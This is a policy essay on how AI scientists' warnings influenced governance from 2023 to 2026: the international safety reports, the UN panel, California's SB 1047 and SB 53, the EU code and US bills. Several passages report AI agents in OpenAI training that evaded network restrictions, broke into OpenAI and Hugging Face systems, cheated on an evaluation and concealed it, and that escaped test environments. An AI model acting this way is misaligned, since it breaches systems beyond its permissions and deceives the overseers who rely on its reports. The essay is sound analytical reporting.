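Governments first tried to settle what was known after a summit at Bletchley Park, in England, in November 2023. Bengio explains in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that they asked him to lead a review modelled on the IPCC. The UK government described the first full edition, from January 2025, as an attempt to build a scientific evidence base for policymakers. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but the writers had full discretion over the content. Governments do not have the power over it that they have over the IPCC's summaries.

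The 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, says that some experts think a loss of human control over AI is implausible, others think it is likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the outcome would be so severe. A minister who reads this gets an accurate picture of how experts are divided, but no help in judging which of them to believe.

The UN General Assembly set up its own panel in August 2025, with a broader remit that covers benefits and human rights but excludes military uses. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the 40-member panel. It said that its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, reflected "broad consensus" and that no member had to endorse every point. According to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, the report makes no policy recommendations, to keep the panel's work from becoming politicised.

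The panel handled economic disagreement well. It set out forecasts of AI's effect on productivity that differ by a factor of ten, and cited a study of the sources of disagreement among experts. Most of the disagreement in that study remained even when experts assumed the same rate of progress in AI, so they disagreed mainly about how economies would absorb it.

The panel was less informative about loss of control. It wrote that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations was accumulating. Researchers who think catastrophe is very unlikely could agree with that statement, since they would not claim a guarantee either. The panel's examples of questions on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions included jobs, biological weapons and the environment, but not the likelihood of losing control, which divides researchers more publicly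 than any of the questions it listed.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complained that the panel had played down the disagreement it was mandated to document. They added that it criticised companies for testing their own products but relied heavily on evidence from developers or groups close to them. The panel named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not publish its members' interests. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected to its definition of AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". A widely used 2019 definition mentioned objectives set by humans, but the panel's does not mention people.

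*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The lack of published declarations of interest is a serious weakness, because a scientific assessment has to persuade people who distrust its writers. Such ties do not show that anyone altered a finding, however, and the panel's next publication was unflattering to OpenAI. The two assessments are also less independent than they look. Bengio has led both, and the UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for the "evidence dilemma", the problem that governments may have to act before the evidence is clear.

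### After the Hugging Face breach

The panel's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, came out on 21 September 2026. It covers events between May and July, when AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The agents also cheated on an evaluation and tried to hide the cheating. No human directed the individual steps. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

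The UN panel distinguished ordinary error from misalignment, the term researchers use for a system competently pursuing the wrong goal. Random mistakes decrease as a system becomes more competent, but misalignment gets worse, according to the panel's brief as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. The panel did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control.

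In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the panel gave two interpretations of the breach. The "default interpretation" was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one was that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and conceal what they do. The panel also said that its findings were not subject to UN review, which answers one question Tucker and colleagues raised in July.

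In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued on 6 October that the panel had treated the breach as a technical mystery when it was a failure of corporate oversight, and had pushed aside established tools such as company liability. They were applying Bender and Gebru's 2023 argument to an event that Russell's supporters regard as confirming their own.

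Both readings can be true, since a company can train agents that pursue the wrong goals and also fail to contain them. For policy, the important disagreement is whether better containment would be enough. If it would, governments can rely on the security rules and liability that other industries already face. If more capable agents will learn to get around containment, companies must also change how they train agents, and perhaps stop building some kinds until they can do so.

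The breach has narrowed the dispute in one respect. Sceptics can no longer say, as they could before 2026, that agents broke rules in pursuit of unassigned goals only in artificial laboratory tests, and the critics of the UN panel do not deny what the agents did. There is no comparable evidence that researchers have moved closer on the chance of extinction. AI Impacts published a new survey in September 2026, but researchers had answered it in December 2024, before the breach. The forecasters in the 2024 collaboration had expected that even a finding that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown would close only a twentieth of the gap between them, and the agents at OpenAI did not go that far.

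## What AI scientists' warnings have changed in law and policy

Since 2023, AI researchers have used most of the methods that scientists tried in the disputes over fallout, ozone and recombinant DNA. They have signed public appeals, advised ministers, led official reviews and drafted rules. No government has stopped or slowed the development of frontier AI as a result. Researchers have had more influence on particular texts, such as a California law and a European code.

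### The two appeals of 2023

Eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter. Its signatories, including Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk, asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

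LeCun and Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, opposed the pause, and the researchers who put present harms first thought the signatories were worried about the wrong dangers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. No leading laboratory paused, and in July Musk announced an AI company of his own. The Decoder later concluded that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace. Biologists had paused some research voluntarily in 1974, but their profession was small and they put off only two kinds of experiment. An AI company that paused in 2023 would have risked losing customers to its rivals, and nobody could have checked whether the rivals had stopped too.

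On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaigning group in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed it, agreeing that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, which was easier for them because the statement proposed no policy.

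Politicians responded to this warning. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days earlier, and in June he announced a summit, held at Bletchley Park in November. At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the 22-word warning aloud in her annual speech that September and proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the IPCC.

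Scientists' warnings were one of several influences on the summit. They help explain why Sunak focused it on the dangers of frontier AI rather than on jobs or discrimination. But ChatGPT had already made AI a political issue, and Sunak also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain.

Their influence on President Biden is harder to trace. In October 2023 he ordered developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen faked images of himself and his dog, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to his worries. Donald Trump rescinded the order soon after he returned to office in 2025, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

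Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" with company executives and other invited experts. According to WFTV, his working group recommended in 2024 that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and on safeguards. But bills on political deepfakes, high-risk systems and personal data all failed. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue that the secrecy was partly to blame because it kept the press and the public from understanding why Congress needed to act. They had asked Schumer for public hearings, so they are defending their own advice. Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning the negotiations.

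### A Californian bill that divided researchers

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). He wanted to require developers of very expensive models to guard against "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and to be able to shut their models down. The campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety helped sponsor the bill.

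In August Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders to support the bill, calling it the minimum for effective regulation. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose collection of labelled images had helped start the current boom, wrote in *Fortune* that the bill would harm universities and small companies. She argued that developers could not predict every misuse of their models, and that the shutdown rule would discourage them from releasing models for anyone to download. LeCun and Ng also opposed the bill.

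People on both sides had interests in the outcome. Li had just founded a company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's investment firm, which was campaigning against the bill. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that could have sold safety tests, and he gave up his stake after critics complained. These interests don't explain the whole dispute, because LeCun and Hinton had disagreed about the danger long before anyone drafted the bill. Their disagreement mattered more here because a developer's liability would depend on how much danger it should have foreseen.

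OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and so did several Californian Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic asked for changes. In August Wiener dropped a proposed new state agency and limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Both houses passed it by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was being used in a risky setting. He also wanted rules based on better evidence about how the technology was developing.

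### The working group and the second bill

The same day, Newsom announced that Li and other experts would help California develop "workable guardrails". Li led the working group with Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They published a draft in March 2025 and a final report in June.

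Citing the histories of tobacco and fossil fuels, the group recommended that AI companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders check their claims, that the law protect employees who report problems, and that someone collect reports of accidents. It did not endorse a bill or try to settle how likely a catastrophe was, but it noted that evidence of some serious risks had grown since its draft in March.

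Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, early in 2025, which at first mainly protected whistleblowers and proposed a public computing centre. Three weeks after the final report, he added rules on publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10<sup>26</sup> training operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
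| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and more for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
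| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

### Why did the second bill succeed?

Newsom may have signed the second bill because the researchers were by then no longer arguing in public, an expert group had issued its report, and the bill demanded much less of companies than the first.

The division among researchers did not stop legislators from passing SB 1047, but it probably mattered more to the governor. A politician who rejects a safety bill needs to show that he has not ignored the scientists, and Newsom could point to Li. But the evidence for this is indirect. He did not mention the dispute in his veto message, and his main objection was different from hers. Even if every researcher had supported the bill, he would still have faced pressure from the companies and from Pelosi.

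The change in content explains more. Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for covering only the largest models and ignoring how people used them, but he signed SB 53, which does the same, so those objections were probably not decisive. The main differences are that SB 53 has no general duty to prevent harm, no shutdown rule and no audits. For a model whose training cost $100 million, the maximum fine for a first offence fell from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and other large companies fought it much less than they had fought SB 1047. Most of them already published some kind of safety framework, so the law would not cost them much.

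Wiener took much of the new text of SB 53 from the working group's recommendations, and Newsom cited its report when he signed the bill. Li's part in writing the report also made it difficult to present the bill as one camp's project. Researchers who disagree about extinction can agree that a company should publish its safety plans and report its accidents, just as rival experts could support the greenhouse rule in the fumigant example. The group had also favoured outside checks, and an earlier version of the bill required audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement before the final votes.

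New York offers a partial comparison. Its legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025 without convening a working group. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53. This suggests that a state would probably have passed some transparency law without an expert report, and that governors were unlikely to accept anything much stronger. By the test used in the earlier cases, the working group's influence on SB 53 and the dissenting scientists' influence on the 2024 veto were both *contributory*. The scientists who campaigned for SB 1047 got no law that year, but some of the bill's provisions have reappeared in Congress.

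### The European code

In Europe the experts began with a law already in force, the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" but does not specify how. The Act calls for a code of practice to fill in the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must satisfy regulators in some other way.

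In September 2024 the European Commission chose 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including Bengio, who chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Nearly 1,000 companies, academics and campaign groups could comment. The experts published three drafts, then a final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. Companies that sign its safety chapter must examine their models for four dangers: help with biological and similar weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. In most cases they must also bring in outside evaluators. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, and two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

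Industry pushed hard against the code. Meta said in February 2025 that it would not sign the code as it stood, and the American government sent objections in April. Just before the final version appeared, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to parts of the Act. The Commission refused. But the code's safety section shrank from 16 commitments in the third draft to ten in the final version, partly because the experts merged some of them. Risks such as large-scale discrimination also moved off the list that every signatory had to assess. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained that the model companies had their own workshops with the chairs while campaigners had much less access.

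OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The experts' influence was *contributory*, because the Act had already created the duty and the Commission could have written rules itself. Their work is easiest to see in the code's details, such as its requirements for outside evaluation and quick reporting of incidents. SB 53 requires no audits and usually allows 15 days for reporting. Expert advice and industry lobbying shaped both the code and SB 53 in the same year. The most important difference is probably that European legislators had already made safety duties binding, so the companies could argue only about what these required.

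### A ban until scientists agree

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, in which Hinton, Bengio and the other signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. More than 850 public figures signed, according to Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development*. They included politicians and celebrities from left and right. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) notes that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, co-founded the institute.

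The proposal would reverse the usual effect of expert disagreement, because a divided profession would keep the ban in place. The statement therefore appeals to people who think developers should bear the burden of proof. Opponents can object that a fairly small group of dissenters could block the technology indefinitely. The signatories did not explain how to measure agreement.

No government adopted the ban. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency could oversee it. Sanders has cited Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction, according to Common Dreams. The bill has not become law, and its sponsors had other reasons to distrust large technology companies. The verdict on the 2025 statement is *not shown*.

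### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research. According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter.

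The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support. Their position resembles that of DuPont in 1986, which would accept limits on CFCs if its competitors had to accept them too. But DuPont's executives were responding to outside scientists, whereas many of the AI companies' own scientists signed this letter.

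Policymakers also received other advice that month. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Nvidia and other technology companies had urged them four days earlier not to ban open models. A group of economists had called for stronger regulation, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body.

In September Amodei wrote an essay urging companies to slow the development of frontier AI, and OpenAI and xAI supported him. The opposition came from the government. White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the idea that humanity would soon go extinct a "hoax". Vice President JD Vance rejected a "one-world governance structure". Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee responsible, said it was naive to limit American companies and expect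 China to follow. Governments that wanted nuclear tests had used much the same argument about the Soviet Union, but a pause in AI training would be harder to verify than a halt to atmospheric nuclear tests.

By December the American government had not agreed to build the tools the employees wanted, so their letter's effect on policy is rated *not shown*. But the employees did make it difficult to claim that only outsiders wanted a way to slow AI down.

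### The letter on containment

Over the summer several companies disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. On 13 October 2026 researchers responded with an open letter calling for an international body to enforce safety standards. Reuters reported around 400 signatories (*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026), and dpa-AFX counted 463 from 34 countries, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell.

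According to dpa-AFX, they asked that developers initially confine any model capable of cyberattacks to computers with no outside connection, a practice known as air gapping. They also wanted an international body to set standards for safely giving such models wider access. Companies would have to report containment failures to that body, which would eventually make them public.

These demands were much more specific than those in the 2023 appeals, and a researcher could support all three without believing that AI might cause extinction. Even so, LeCun did not sign, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. He regards the breaches mainly as engineering failures, which do not in themselves show an existential danger. The signatories partly agreed, blaming some incidents on "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International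 Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed, compared the proposed register to the way airlines learn from one another's accidents.

No government had created the international body by early December. Four days before the letter came out, Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology commissioner, had said that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). In September, also before the letter, the Canadian AI minister, Evan Solomon, had discussed a separate idea, a council to evaluate models, with his counterparts in the G7 group of rich democracies (Arab48). American legislators had also proposed mandatory incident reporting before October. So far the verdict is *not shown*, although seven or eight weeks is very little time to set up an international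 body.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, two weeks before the containment letter, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their tools from hacking into other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump called the agreement "almost like a constitution". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

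No agency can enforce the accord. Even the voluntary rules that followed the Asilomar conference had more force, because the National Institutes of Health could withdraw a university's grants. At a White House meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then, they also aim to have independent board committees meet to review whether they are complying.

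Scientists' influence on the accord is *not shown*. Independent researchers had asked for outside audits for years, and the accord includes them. But the administration also faced an election in five weeks, widespread news stories about rogue agents, and local anger about data centres. The companies preferred promises to a law. People in the industry had also given money to Trump's allies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports Trump, according to The Straits Times.

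### Congress after the election

When Trump announced the accord, Senate talks on a safety bill between Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had just stalled. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described one idea, which would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

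Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate's bipartisan AI safety talks. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the resulting bill would let the industry police itself. People who had warned together about AI therefore disagreed on what Congress should do. On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that their committee would not act before the election.

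In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent said that slowing AI development would be good (The Straits Times). In another September poll, by AP-NORC, 64 per cent thought that AI was developing too fast (Associated Press, via WPXI).

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. People often oppose data centres because of electricity prices, and the poll question combined them with AI, so the poll does not show how many voters were acting on scientists' warnings.

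Members of Congress now have several competing proposals.

| Proposal | Backers | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Companies must be able to shut their systems down, and the Homeland Security Department could order them to do so after a serious incident |
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent audits and incident reports; the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk |
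| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent) and Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists |
| Anthropic's draft | Nobody in Congress yet | Regular outside evaluations; only a federal judge could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request |

Several ideas in these bills also appeared in the California dispute. Lieu's bill revives the shutdown rule and the $100 million threshold from SB 1047, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Under Anthropic's draft, a court could stop a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*. SB 53 uses the same numbers to define catastrophic risk,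 and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) confirms that the draft borrows language from California's laws. No recent incident has come near that level of harm. San Francisco voters have elected Wiener to Congress, where he wants federal safety standards verified by independent experts.

Legislators have not agreed on what should happen to the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from requiring developers to do anything new on audits, incident reports or risk disclosure. Trahan now wants federal rules to replace only weaker state laws, and she may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lieu hoped to pass his bill before the old Congress ended in January. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill might not cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face, which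 began during a company's test of an unreleased model.

Democrats also disagree about who should write the bill. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a select committee on AI. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see details first, and Cruz thinks taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense" (WFTV). Schumer won re-election as the Democrats' leader on 1 December, and his spokeswoman said he would make AI a top priority.

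The new Democratic majorities are too small to override a veto by a president who has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation. Lau and colleagues put them at no less than 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Cruz has said he hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk. According to WPXI, Owen Daniels of Georgetown University advises Democrats to build on the legislative framework that the White House published in March. WPXI describes that framework as covering children, electricity costs, copyright, censorship and education, but not loss of control over AI.

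Scientists still provide much of the language of this debate. In November Hinton said Congress had "maybe a year" to act, and Representative Yassamin Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists at AI companies would have to warn legislators before Congress regulated the industry. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, thinks the debate has followed the industry's lead for too long (Common Dreams). In early December a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt frontier AI development, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement. The companies' first deadlines under the accord fall at the end of December and January, so the new Congress will soon be able to see whether they have kept their promises.
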